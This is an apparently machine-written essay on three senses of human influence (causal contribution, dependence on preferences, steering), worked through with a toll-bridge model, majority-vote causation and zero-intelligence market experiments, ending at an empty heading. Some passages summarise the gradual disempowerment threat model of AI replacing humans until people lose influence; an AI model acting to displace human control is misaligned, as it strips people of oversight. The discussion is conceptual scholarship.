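# Three senses of human influence: contributing to outcomes, outcomes depending on what people want, and steering

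## Three claims that "humans influence the outcome" can make

Many outcomes, such as the price of bread, the result of an election or the traffic in a city, come from large numbers of people acting at once. Historians, political scientists and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask how much influence people have over such outcomes, but they can mean different things by "influence". For example, the claim that commuters influence a city's morning traffic may mean only that the traffic consists of their journeys, so what they do helps to cause it (causal contribution). It may mean that the traffic would be different if the commuters wanted something different, such as a view of the river or a later start (dependence on preferences). Or it may mean that somebody, perhaps a traffic department, has a pattern in mind, watches the roads and acts when the traffic departs from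 that pattern (steering).

To distinguish the three claims, we can write *w* for what everyone wants, *a* for what everyone does, *c* for the circumstances (roads, laws, prices, weather) and *O* for the outcome. Preferences and circumstances lead to actions, *a* = *f*(*w*, *c*). Actions and circumstances then lead to the outcome, *O* = *g*(*a*, *c*).

An invented city illustrates what the letters stand for. Each morning 10,000 commuters cross a river, by a bridge or by a ring road. The ring road takes 25 minutes however many people use it. The bridge takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 500 cars. If all the commuters want only the quickest journey, 7,500 cars end up on the bridge, because both routes then take 25 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

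Causal contribution concerns *a*. A person's action contributes to an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together sufficed for the outcome and would not have sufficed without it. Suppose the outcome is that crossing the bridge takes more than 20 minutes, which requires at least 5,001 cars. With 7,500 cars the delay is overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than it needs, and any one driver could have stayed home without ending it. Each driver still contributes, because her car and 5,000 of the others were enough to cause the delay, although those 5,000 alone were not. The philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed causes in a similar way in 1965, and Assadi uses his analysis in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025) for an argument about humanity's long-run prospects.

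The outcome *O* depends on people's preferences if it would be different had they acted on other wants *w′* in the same circumstances *c*. Formally, *g*(*f*(*w′*, *c*), *c*) must differ from *g*(*f*(*w*, *c*), *c*), where *w* stands for their actual wants. If all 10,000 commuters came to like the view from the ring road enough to accept five extra minutes for it, traffic on the bridge would settle at 5,000 cars instead of 7,500. The traffic therefore depends on what the commuters want, at least when all their preferences change by that much.

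Steering requires an individual or collective agent that has a target *O\**, can observe *O*, and can act to bring *O* back when it departs from the target. Suppose the traffic department wants a 20-minute crossing. It counts cars and charges a toll, raising it when more than 5,000 cars come and lowering it when fewer do. If the commuters still care only about time and money, a toll that matters as much to them as five minutes of travel time achieves the target. The department doesn't need to know that figure beforehand, because it adjusts the toll as it goes.

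*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of control on a loop of this kind, which it divides into sensing, decision-making and intervention. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so a controller needs both the loop and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way. A department whose toll may never exceed the value of one minute could watch and correct all year without getting the bridge below 7,000 cars. Control in this sense is therefore close to successful steering.

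Control is relative to a person and to a level. Each commuter steers a car, because each has a destination, can see the road and can turn the wheel, but none of them steers the number of cars on the bridge. Similarly, according to TU Wien's *Are We Losing Control?*, software engineers make deliberate decisions about their programs, but existing tools and the surrounding culture do more to shape the result. Steering the larger outcome is even harder over long periods, because the person who sets the target may not live to see how the outcome departs from it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, doubts that an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done much with a lasting and foreseeable effect on today's world. Such a person could easily have contributed to industrialisation by working in a mill.

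### Depending on what people do, or on what they want

An outcome can depend on people's actions without depending on their preferences. Suppose the ring road closes, so all 10,000 commuters now take the bridge and the crossing lasts 30 minutes. The queue consists of their cars and would vanish if they stayed at home. But they join it whether they hate the bridge or enjoy it, because they have to get to work. In the notation, *g* still responds to *a*, but *f* now gives the same action for a wide range of wants.

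Competition can limit people's options, as the closed road does. In Assadi's historical example, larger farming populations gradually left hunter-gatherers with the options of migrating, dying or taking up farming. A group that took up farming under those conditions helped farming spread, and its preference for the old life made little difference.

Replacement works differently, because it leaves the individual free to act on her wants. With both roads open again, suppose one driver comes to dislike the bridge and moves to the ring road. Her departure makes the bridge about a tenth of a second quicker, so another driver takes her place and the count returns to 7,500. She has the journey she wanted, but the traffic pattern is unchanged. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly expect that decision-makers who resist pressure to hand human work to AI will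 eventually lose their places to those who do not.

The two mechanisms, pressure and replacement, require different evidence. To show that pressure forced an action, one would look for people in the same position who acted alike despite wanting different things. To show replacement, one would check whether, after somebody acted differently, another person took the original action instead. Evidence that everybody took part in a process does not establish whether either mechanism was present.

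### Whose preferences change, and by how much

"The outcome depends on what people want" is incomplete until one specifies whose wants would change and by how much. In the city with both roads open, different changes give quite different answers.

| Change in what commuters want | Cars on the bridge |
|---|---|
| No change: all want the quickest journey | 7,500 |
| One driver now insists on the ring road | 7,500 |
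| 2,500 drivers insist on the ring road | 7,500 |
| A bare majority, 5,001 drivers, insist on it | 4,999 |
| All 10,000 would accept one extra minute to use it | 7,000 |
| All 10,000 would accept five extra minutes to use it | 5,000 |

Changing the preferences of one commuter, or even a quarter of them, doesn't change the number of cars on the bridge, because enough other drivers remain to fill it until the two routes take equally long. Beyond a quarter, each additional commuter who decides to avoid the bridge removes one car from it. A slight change in everyone's preferences has some effect, but less than a strong change in a majority's. So two analysts could agree about the traffic, yet one would find that it doesn't depend on preferences after varying a single commuter's, while the other would find that it depends on them heavily after varying everyone's.

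If the department is steering traffic to keep 5,000 cars on the bridge, and the commuters come to value the view from the ring road at one minute, the department can keep the count the same by lowering the toll from five minutes' worth to four. Within the range that the toll can offset, the traffic now depends on the department's target instead of the commuters' taste for the view. Who sets the target, and whether the commuters can vote that person out, determine whether the traffic still depends in some wider sense on what the commuters want.

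Claims about humanity as a whole often leave the same choice unstated. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales is concerned with the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He counts this influence as human whether it comes from democratic consultation or one dictator's whims. In this sense, humanity could keep its influence while nearly every person had none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that the scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people.

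Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. This notion has a narrower reference group. It compares that future with the world as it would be if the actors who were dominant before the competition had been able to choose its course deliberately. The comparison gives those actors a power they lacked but doesn't change what they want, so it can show that nobody with power chose the result, but not whether the result would have been different if people had wanted something else.

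### Having influence and using it

In the case where commuters value the ring road's view at five minutes, traffic on the bridge settles at 5,000 cars with no toll. That is the number the department wants, so it switches the toll off and keeps counting cars. The department is doing nothing to the traffic, but it still has influence over it because it would charge again if the count rose. This is standby control, in which the controller leaves a process alone while it goes as wanted and would intervene if it did not.

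Chin and colleagues allow for this. On their account, a decision to do nothing can be a turn of the control loop, after which sensing resumes. They also deny that anyone controls an outcome that is a foregone conclusion, such as the sunrise, which arrives on time whatever people do. These two remarks are in slight tension, since the department's target is also being met by inaction. The difference is presumably that the department could respond to a disturbance such as a surge of cars, while nobody could respond to a late sunrise. Bales similarly defines one party's power over another as an ability, which the holder may or may not exercise.

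An outcome can also depend on preferences that never change. If the commuters' tastes stay the same for twenty years, the traffic never shifts in response to them, but it would have if they had changed. Unused influence of either kind leaves little evidence. Suppose a second city has the same roads and the same commuters but no power to charge a toll, and its traffic counts match the first city's every day. An observer could tell which city had a controller only by seeing a deviation or a record of how the department handled earlier ones.

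For the same reason, people can lose influence without any visible change in the outcome. If the toll equipment rusts through while it is off, the next morning's traffic is the same as before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a large-scale version, in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but no longer have effective influence over civilisation's direction. The loss counts as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore that influence, so temporary delegation does not qualify.

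### Why the difference matters for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any takeover. Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the concept, argue that these systems now serve people fairly well because people act on them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human labour and thought to function. Competitive AI substitutes would weaken both, and losses in one system would aggravate losses in the others, until people could no longer command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues use "influence", "control" and "steer" side by side. By the "alignment" of a society's systems they mean the degree to which those systems give people what they want. Strictly, this requires only that outcomes match what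 people want, whether or not they happen because people want them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress and neglect how societies absorb a technology.

Another objection, which Chin and colleagues trace to Lee (2021), is that humanity never controlled its future and so cannot lose control of it. The spread of farming seems to support this objection because, according to Assadi, no one chose that path for humanity.

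Taken at face value, the objection concerns steering. No one steers the traffic in the city without a toll, but its commuters cause that traffic, and a large enough change in what they want would alter it. If the ring road closed tomorrow, the traffic could stop depending on what they want. Whether people could lose influence over whole economies and states in a similar way is harder to establish, and it depends on which of the three kinds of influence they had to begin with.

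The cases that follow were chosen because they combine the three claims differently. In a majority vote, people can contribute to a result even when no single voter could have changed it by switching. An experimental market in which traders bid at random separates dependence on preferences from steering, and policy in the United States raises the question of whether citizens who get what they want get it because they want it. Everyone took part in the spread of farming, but nobody chose the overall result. With the ozone treaty and China's birth limits, governments set targets and tried to reach them, though how much the birth limits achieved is disputed. Oil-funded states are relevant to what happens to people's influence when their government needs them less.

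## A majority vote: contributing without being decisive

Eleven people choose between two candidates, Mr B and Mr G, by simple majority, and nobody may abstain. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern compare two ways Mr B could win: by 11 votes to 0, or by 6 to 5. At 6–5, any one of his supporters could have made him lose by switching, but at 11–0 none of them could, because the victory is overdetermined, like the delay on the crowded bridge.

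### Which votes caused the result?

The law's usual test of causation is the but-for test: an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. David Lewis built a philosophical theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple version of it. Majority voting shows one reason for the doubt. If Mr B beats Mr G 6–5, each of his six votes is decisive and passes the test, because Mr G would have won if any one of those voters had switched. If Mr B wins 11–0, one switch would only have made the result 10–1. By the but-for test, then, none of the eleven votes caused his victory, even though together they produced it.

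Lewis's full theory counts slightly more things as causes, because it lets a cause work through a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. But a single vote in an 11–0 result still doesn't count as a cause of Mr B's victory. The tally depends on that vote, since it would otherwise have been 10–1, but the victory doesn't depend on the tally being 11–0 instead of 10–1.

The standard repair is the sufficient-set test. Under this test, a vote is a cause if it belongs to some set of the votes actually cast that is enough to produce the result, but would not be enough without that vote. Each driver likewise contributed to the delay on the bridge. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) credits the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré with the original version of the test, and Richard Wright with developing it in detail.

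At 11–0, any six votes are enough to elect Mr B and five are not, so each vote in a set of six is necessary for that set to be enough. Each voter belongs to 252 of the 462 possible sets of six, so all eleven votes were causes. At 6–5, the only such set is Mr B's six supporters, which excludes the people who voted for Mr G.

An example from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, shows why lawyers might want such a test. Two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 50 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the but-for test, each company could correctly argue that the fish would have died anyway. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the sufficient-set test and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it. Wright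 is not neutral, but Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, had already called his work the most successful and influential in the field.

The test has a known gap. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes an assassin who shoots a man at 3 a.m., unaware that a rival killed him at 2:30. Her shot would have been enough to kill him, so it passes the test, although it killed nobody. A similar problem could arise if a chairman called on the eleven voters one at a time, declared Mr B elected at the sixth vote and then let the others state their votes for the record. The gap can be ignored when officials count all the ballots together after voting closes, because no vote comes too late to contribute.

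Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same verdict on the 11–0 vote in a different way. They keep the but-for test but allow it to be applied in altered circumstances, which they call contingencies. If five of the other ten had voted for Mr G, the result would have been 6–5 and the remaining voter's choice would have decided it, so her vote counts as a cause of the actual victory too. The use of contingencies needs a limit, which Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* with an example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Imagining that Suzy never threw isn't enough to make Billy's throw a cause. The bottle would also have to break with the actual facts about Billy's rock restored, including the fact that it never hit.

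Even so, allowing contingencies creates problems in analyzing elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17–2, only the votes for A are causes. But if there is a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes, the two votes for B also become causes of A's victory. Had eight of A's supporters voted for C, a B supporter who joined them would have produced a tie. Halpern has since tightened the definition so that one may hold facts fixed as they were but may not imagine other people voting differently. Under this version, no single vote caused the 11–0 victory, but any six votes together did, and each vote is part of a cause. He adds that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) found that one of the twelve definitions he examined is equivalent to the tightened one. At least for a majority vote between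 two candidates, a vote belongs to a sufficient set exactly when it is part of a cause.

Berker's *How Your Vote Determines a Winner* raises a more radical objection, that votes ground the result rather than cause it. Under majority rule, winning consists in having more votes, whereas a car's movement is separate from the push that causes it. If Berker is right, "causal contribution" is the wrong name for what voters do, though presumably the same votes would still count as contributing to the result.

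### How far each voter was from deciding it

These tests only sort votes into causes and non-causes. To distinguish a narrow win from a landslide, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility. For a vote that was a cause, the degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that vote decisive. A vote that wasn't a cause has degree 0.

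Suppose Mr B has *b* votes and Mr G has *g*, with an odd total. Moving *k* votes across leaves them with *b* − *k* and *g* + *k*. A remaining vote for Mr B is decisive when he leads by exactly one, so *b* − *k* = *g* + *k* + 1, which gives *k* = (*b* − *g* − 1)/2. For eleven voters this yields:

| Result | Votes passing the but-for test | Votes passing the sufficient-set test | *k* | Degree of responsibility of each winning vote |
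|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8–3 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 9–2 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 10–1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 11–0 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 1/6 |

The degree depends only on the margin, not on the size of the electorate. In a town that elects Mr B by 1,006 votes to 995, each of his supporters has a degree of 1/6, the same as in an 11–0 vote.

The degrees add up to 6 at 6–5 and to 11/6 at 11–0, so they aren't shares of anything. It is more useful to read *k* + 1 as the size of the smallest group, including the voter, whose change of mind would have reversed the result. We can therefore also use the measure of one person's contribution to find how many people's preferences would have had to change.

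*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern don't offer it as a measure of moral responsibility, because it ignores intentions and the alternatives a person had. They account for ignorance separately with a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what she knows. A supporter of Mr B who thought 6–5 and 11–0 equally likely would have a degree of blame of 7/12, the average of 1 and 1/6.

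### The chance of deciding a national election

Before an election, a voter doesn't know the margin, so she can only estimate her chance of being decisive. The Banzhaf measure estimates it from the voting rule alone. It treats all combinations of the other voters' choices as equally likely and gives the fraction in which her vote would decide the outcome. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla vote by majority rule, Ben and Carla can both vote yes, both vote no, or split in two ways. Ann's vote is decisive only when they split, so her Banzhaf measure is 2/4, or one half.

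The measure is more informative when votes have different weights. Suppose Ann holds 50 per cent of a company's shares, Ben 49 and Carla 1, and a motion needs 51 per cent to pass. Ann is decisive in three of the four ways the other two can vote. Ben and Carla are each decisive in only one case, when Ann votes for the motion and the third shareholder votes against it, so they have equal voting power even though Ben holds 49 times as many shares.

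For each of the eleven voters the measure is 252/1,024, or about a quarter. In an electorate of 100 million it is still about 1 in 12,500, but only if the coins are almost perfectly fair. If each voter independently had a 51 per cent chance of choosing Mr B, the probability of a tie would be practically zero. Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, also question how to understand "had she voted differently". They think it is arguably more plausible to trace the causal effects of her vote, in which case someone whose choice sways her neighbours could make a difference through them.

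An estimate for an actual election has to use a forecast instead of coin flips. In US presidential elections, it also has to account for the Electoral College, where nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins that state. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) therefore multiplied the probability that a voter's state is necessary for an Electoral College win by the probability that the state's vote is tied if it is necessary. They took both probabilities from state-by-state forecasts based on polls a week before the 2008 election. They estimated that the average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency, and that voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance.

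Nobody can check such numbers against a record of tied presidential elections, so a bound that needs no detailed forecast is useful. The philosopher Toby Ord's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) gives one for elections with a single count, assuming only that the probability distribution over vote shares has one peak. A bound of this kind can be derived as follows. Let *n* be the number of voters and *p* the underdog's chance of winning. On the side of the 50 per cent mark away from the peak, the curve is nowhere higher than at the mark itself. The area under that side is at least *p* and its width is one half, so the height at the mark must be at least 2*p*. A tie corresponds to a slice about 1/*n* wide, so its probability is at least roughly 2*p*/*n*. With 100 million voters and an underdog who has a 10 per cent chance, this lower bound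 is roughly 1 in 500 million.

### Is contributing worth anything?

If Mr B's victory is worth $10,000 to a voter and she has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it, her expected gain from voting is a sixtieth of a cent. People vote anyway, which economists call the rational voter paradox. Ord replies that the total value of a better government grows with the population about as fast as the chance of being decisive shrinks. If 300 million people would each be $1,000 better off under Mr B, the same 1 in 60 million chance is worth $5,000 to someone who counts everybody's gains equally. In this argument, the value of a vote still comes entirely from its small chance of being decisive.

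Alvin Goldman's *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999), as summarised in *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), argues that each vote for the winner contributes causally to the victory even if the winner had votes to spare, and that people are morally responsible for outcomes to which they contribute in this way. On this view, a citizen can earn credit for a good government that would have won without her vote. Mladenović and Vasić's *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox* (2024) bases its solution on this partial contribution.

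*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* grants that such votes contribute but questions why that should matter morally. If Mr B wins 11–0, he would have won without any one voter's support. If a voter's only reason for voting is to see him elected, it isn't obvious what her contribution adds to that reason. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) contrasts voting with buying, where a person's choice is usually decisive, and describes a view on which people are mistaken if they think their vote is likely to determine the result of a mass election.

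Abizadeh defends a similar conclusion to Goldman's, but about power. In his example, three assassins push a car over a cliff with a victim in the boot, though any two of them would have been enough. None of them was decisive, but it would be odd to say that nobody exercised power over the victim. Abizadeh concludes that each assassin was partially efficacious and had power together with the others. He therefore rejects the widespread view, which he traces to the political scientist Robert Dahl, that exercising power over someone means causing them to do what they would not otherwise have done.

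Power in Abizadeh's sense requires more than contributing to an outcome. The agent must also favour the outcome, it must come about through her intentional actions, and her favouring it must help explain what she intended. A voter who meant to choose Mr G but marked Mr B's box contributed to Mr B's victory without exercising power over it.

A lasting majority is a harder case for this view. Suppose the same seven people outvote the same four on every question. Each of the eleven has the same Banzhaf measure, and no vote is ever decisive. According to The Journal of Politics Blog's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh's proposed alternative measure, which also counts partial efficacy, gives members of permanent minorities less voting power than other people with an equal vote. Abizadeh calls this the power of numbers. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* discusses the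 rival view, on which the four are merely unlucky in their fellow voters.

Both views are partly right, because one concerns a change in a single voter's preference and the other a change in the preferences of all seven. If one of the seven changed her mind, the old majority would still win 6–5 and she would join the losers. She gets what she wants because six others happen to want it too, which is only correspondence, but the seven as a group get what they want because they want it.

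The philosopher Julia Nefsky asks how an act that makes no difference could help at all. In a summary of her own work (Nefsky 2016, in *Featured Philosop-her*), she says that it can, but that some causal contributions are superfluous and so don't help. Roughly, she thinks an act can help if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen because there are too few acts of that kind. So a vote for Mr B cast while the other ten voters are undecided can help, even if he wins 11–0. If the other ten have already cast binding public votes for him, the eleventh vote is superfluous. The sufficient-set test treats the two votes alike, because it depends only on the final set of conditions, not on what could still have happened when the person voted.

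Goldman's and Abizadeh's position is hard to avoid as an account of credit and blame, since otherwise eleven people could do something together without any of them being responsible for it. It is much weaker as an account of getting one's way, because any one of the eleven who came to prefer Mr G would still have got Mr B.

### Everyone's preferences and nobody's in particular

The 11–0 result depends on the voters' preferences taken together, even though it doesn't depend on any single voter's preference. If everyone came to prefer the other candidate and voted accordingly, the result would reverse, whatever the margin had been. Reversing a margin of 2*k* + 1 votes requires only *k* + 1 of the winner's supporters to switch, which is one at 6–5, six at 11–0, and five million in a national popular vote won by 9,999,999.

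The result of a vote responds to preferences less smoothly than traffic does. When all the commuters came to value the ring road's view slightly, some of them switched routes. If all eleven voters like Mr B less but still prefer him to Mr G, the result stays at 11–0. If the vote is 6–5, a slight change in one wavering supporter's preference can reverse the result. Votes also don't measure how strongly people feel, so six voters who mildly prefer Mr B defeat five who dread him.

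All of this assumes that people vote for the candidate they want. Suppose the eleven vote by show of hands, and Mr B's family owns the only factory in town. They might all raise their hands for him whatever they thought of him. Each vote would still belong to a sufficient set, and each voter's degree of responsibility would still be 1/6, but the result would no longer depend on which candidate they preferred. The tally would be the same if all eleven wanted him, so to tell the two cases apart one would need to know how the vote was held, or how the same people voted in a secret ballot.

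### Does an electorate steer?

Steering requires an agent with a target, and eleven people who each want something don't automatically form one. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that to be an agent, a group must form judgments about how things are, have aims for how they should be, and act on the two together. It must also keep these judgments and aims reasonably consistent, since nobody can act on a plan that contradicts itself.

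Majority voting can fail to deliver that consistency even when every voter is consistent. Suppose the eleven govern a town that can pay for new roads only by raising taxes or borrowing. Four want the roads and would borrow, four want the roads and would raise taxes, and three want no new roads, no tax rise and no borrowing. Voting on each question separately, they approve the roads by 8–3, reject a tax rise by 7–4 and reject borrowing by 7–4. The town has approved the roads and rejected both ways of paying for them, although each voter's own plan was workable.

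List and Pettit show that this is a general problem for procedures that settle connected questions one at a time by majority. A group can still become an agent if its members look at the whole set of decisions and revise it. Eleven people could take a provisional vote, notice that the budget doesn't add up and reopen one of the questions. If they then appointed a road manager, checked progress each month and replaced the manager when the work fell behind, they would be steering.

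A national electorate has no similar occasion to review its own decisions. Chapman (2014) lists four common standards for judging whether electoral participation is effective: individual decisiveness, partisan victory, the production of a mandate and the aggregation of preferences. Of these, a mandate would come closest to giving the electorate a target. But if half of Mr B's voters wanted lower taxes and the other half wanted to be rid of Mr G, his victory doesn't show that they shared a target.

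Voters observe governments and remove them, which looks like the correcting half of a control loop. Each voter can compare the last few years with her own standard and vote against a government that fell short. This may discipline governments even though voters are correcting for different things, and a majority may dismiss a government without agreeing on what the next one should change. A party organisation is a better candidate for steering an election. Its staff want a particular result, follow the polls and send canvassers where the lead is shrinking. The party also has a form of standby control if its supporters stay at home while the lead is safe but would turn out together if called on. After the election, a cabinet can set targets and pursue them in the same way, but the election result alone can't show whether the citizens wanted those targets.

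## A market of random traders: outcomes that follow preferences with nobody steering

Like an election, a market combines what many people want, but usually nobody collects their wants or decides who should get the goods. Economists traditionally attributed the orderly results of markets to each trader's effort to get the best possible deal. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much that effort matters by replacing human traders with computer programs that bid at random.

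The market is a double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time. A new bid has to beat the highest one so far, and a new asking price has to undercut the lowest. When a bid and an asking price meet or cross, the two traders exchange one unit at whichever price was announced first. The experimenter gives each buyer a value for each unit and each seller a cost, which the other traders don't know. A buyer earns her value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus his cost.

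According to *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022), the experiment grew out of a course on program trading that Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash. Six students bought and six sold. Supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86, and although the students knew neither curve, their prices soon settled in the low eighties. Sunder then had them write programs to trade in their place. The programs did not resemble one another or the students' own trading, but their prices also settled between $82 and $86, with more volatility.

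The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so Gode and Sunder wrote one with a one-line strategy. A buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and the buyer's value, and a seller's program asked for a random amount between the seller's cost and $200. The program had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to increase its profit. Twelve copies trading with one another captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains, almost the same as the students had. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

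*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes how the 1993 paper compared humans and two kinds of trading program under five sets of values and costs. Each market had 12 traders. The humans were graduate business students, who traded for four minutes at a time, while the programs traded for 30 seconds. One group of programs followed the no-loss rule and never offered a price at which they would lose money. The other group picked random whole-number prices from 1 to 200, whatever the unit was worth to them.

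| Traders | How they chose prices | Share of possible gains captured |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | By their own judgment | Close to 99% |
| Random programs with the no-loss rule | At random, but never at a loss | Close to 99% |
| Unrestricted random programs | At random from 1 to 200 | No more than about 90% |

The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The last column compares the total gain with the largest total the market could have produced, but it doesn't show how the gain was divided among the traders. Ladley reports that the unrestricted programs' individual profits were furthest from the theoretical prediction. The students' profits moved slightly closer to the prediction from one trading day to the next, but the programs' profits did not, presumably because the programs couldn't learn.

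### How random bids reach the right buyers

A smaller market makes the result easier to understand. Suppose four buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6 and 4, four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each wants to trade one unit. The total gain is largest when the buyers at 10 and 8 buy from the sellers at 3 and 5, which gives (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10. Any price between 6 and 7 would lead to these trades, because only those four traders would gain by trading at that price.

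The no-loss rule doesn't guarantee this result. The buyer at 10 could buy from the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 7, and so on down to the buyer at 4 and the seller at 3. Nobody would lose, but each trade would gain only 1, so the total gain would be 4 out of a possible 10. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) uses a similar example to explain why the auction's rules matter too.

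The auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest asking price. When each buyer's program bids at random between zero and her value, the chance of a bid above 5 is 1 in 2 for the buyer at 10, 3 in 8 for the buyer at 8, 1 in 6 for the buyer at 6, and zero for the buyer at 4. The buyers who will pay the most therefore tend to hold the highest bid, the sellers who will accept the least tend to hold the lowest asking price, and they tend to trade with each other first. Once the buyers at 10 and 8 and the sellers at 3 and 5 have traded, the remaining buyers will pay at most 6 and the remaining sellers want at least 7, so trading stops.

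This is only a tendency. Sunder describes a simplified market with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of other traders who might prevent it. In the worst case, random bidding captures an average of about 80 per cent of the possible gain.

The unrestricted programs have no such stopping point. Given enough time, their bids and asking prices cross for everyone, and all four units change hands. The buyers' values add up to 28 and the sellers' costs to 24, so the gain is again 4. If each buyer valued the good at 2 more, the same four units would change hands, at prices drawn from the same range. These programs' actions contribute to the outcome but don't respond to what anyone wants, so the outcome doesn't either. The no-loss rule lets wants affect the outcome by limiting each trader's offers, and in this kind of auction that limit is nearly enough to make the outcome follow what the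 traders want.

### What buyers want and what they can pay

Now suppose the buyers value the good at 12, 10, 8 and 6, and everyone still follows the no-loss rule. The third buyer's value of 8 is above the third seller's cost of 7, so the competitive outcome is three units sold at a price between 7 and 8. The number of units sold has changed because the buyers' preferences have changed.

Whether the outcome changes depends on whose wants change. If only the buyer at 10 comes to value the good at 12, nothing changes, since she was already buying it. If only the buyer at 6 comes to value it at 8, that is enough to produce the third sale. She is decisive, like a voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election. Unlike a ballot, her bid can also reflect how strongly she wants the good.

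That requires money. With the original values, if no buyer has more than 4 to spend, only the seller with a cost of 3 can find a customer. One unit trades, and competition among the four buyers raises its price to 4.

| What the good is worth to the buyers | What each can spend | Units sold | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4 | At least 10 | 2 | 6 to 7 |
| 12, 10, 8, 6 | At least 12 | 3 | 7 to 8 |
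| 10, 8, 6, 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 12, 10, 8, 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Between the first row and the third, sales fall although nobody's preferences have changed. Between the third row and the fourth, everybody wants the good more but the outcome stays the same, so the buyers can no longer get more by wanting more. They can still refuse to buy, because if they all came to value the good at less than 3, even the last sale would disappear. The outcome therefore still depends on their preferences, but it changes only if those preferences weaken enough.

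The one unit also doesn't necessarily go to the buyer who wants it most, since all four can offer the same amount. If programs bid for them at random between 0 and 4, each buyer has the same chance of getting it, and the average gain is 4, compared with 10 when money was no obstacle. If the buyer who values the good at 6 then receives extra money, she can outbid two people who value it more. The outcome in this market is the same whether buyers are short of money because of a bad harvest, a tax or wages lost to automation.

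Outside the laboratory, as Tubaro points out, what people are willing to pay depends on their income as well as their preferences. A poor family that badly needs heating may be willing to pay less for fuel than a rich family that wants a warm garage. A market could capture 99 per cent of the possible gains, measured in money, and still leave the poor family cold. The efficiency figure therefore measures only how well a market serves wants backed by money.

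### Is the no-loss rule part of the market?

Gode and Sunder regarded the no-loss rule as a budget constraint. On this view, the market imposes the rule because traders have to be able to pay, so the result is due mainly to the market's structure.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject this interpretation. Suppose a buyer brings an amount of money *M* to a market and values the good at *v*. The organisers have good reason to cap her bid *b* at *M*, because otherwise she might be unable to pay. They have no reason to cap it at *v*, and couldn't enforce that limit without knowing *v*. The programs' rule was *b* ≤ *v*, which follows from *b* ≤ *M* only if nobody brings more money than the good is worth to them. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore describe the no-loss rule as a minimal form of individual rationality, meaning that traders only attempt trades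 that don't leave them worse off.

Tubaro agrees that it isn't a budget constraint. She adds that the experiment required traders with several units to buy their most valuable unit or sell their cheapest one first, which also assumes they are somewhat consistent.

The critics are right about this, and the example with only 4 to spend shows why it matters. The limit in that example comes from money and reveals little about what the buyers want, whereas the programs' limits came from the values themselves. Gode and Sunder called their programs "zero intelligence", which accurately describes their bidding strategy, but each program already had an exact figure for what a unit was worth. A person choosing a flat or a pension might find it harder to work out that figure than to bid.

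### What survives Cliff and Bruten's objection

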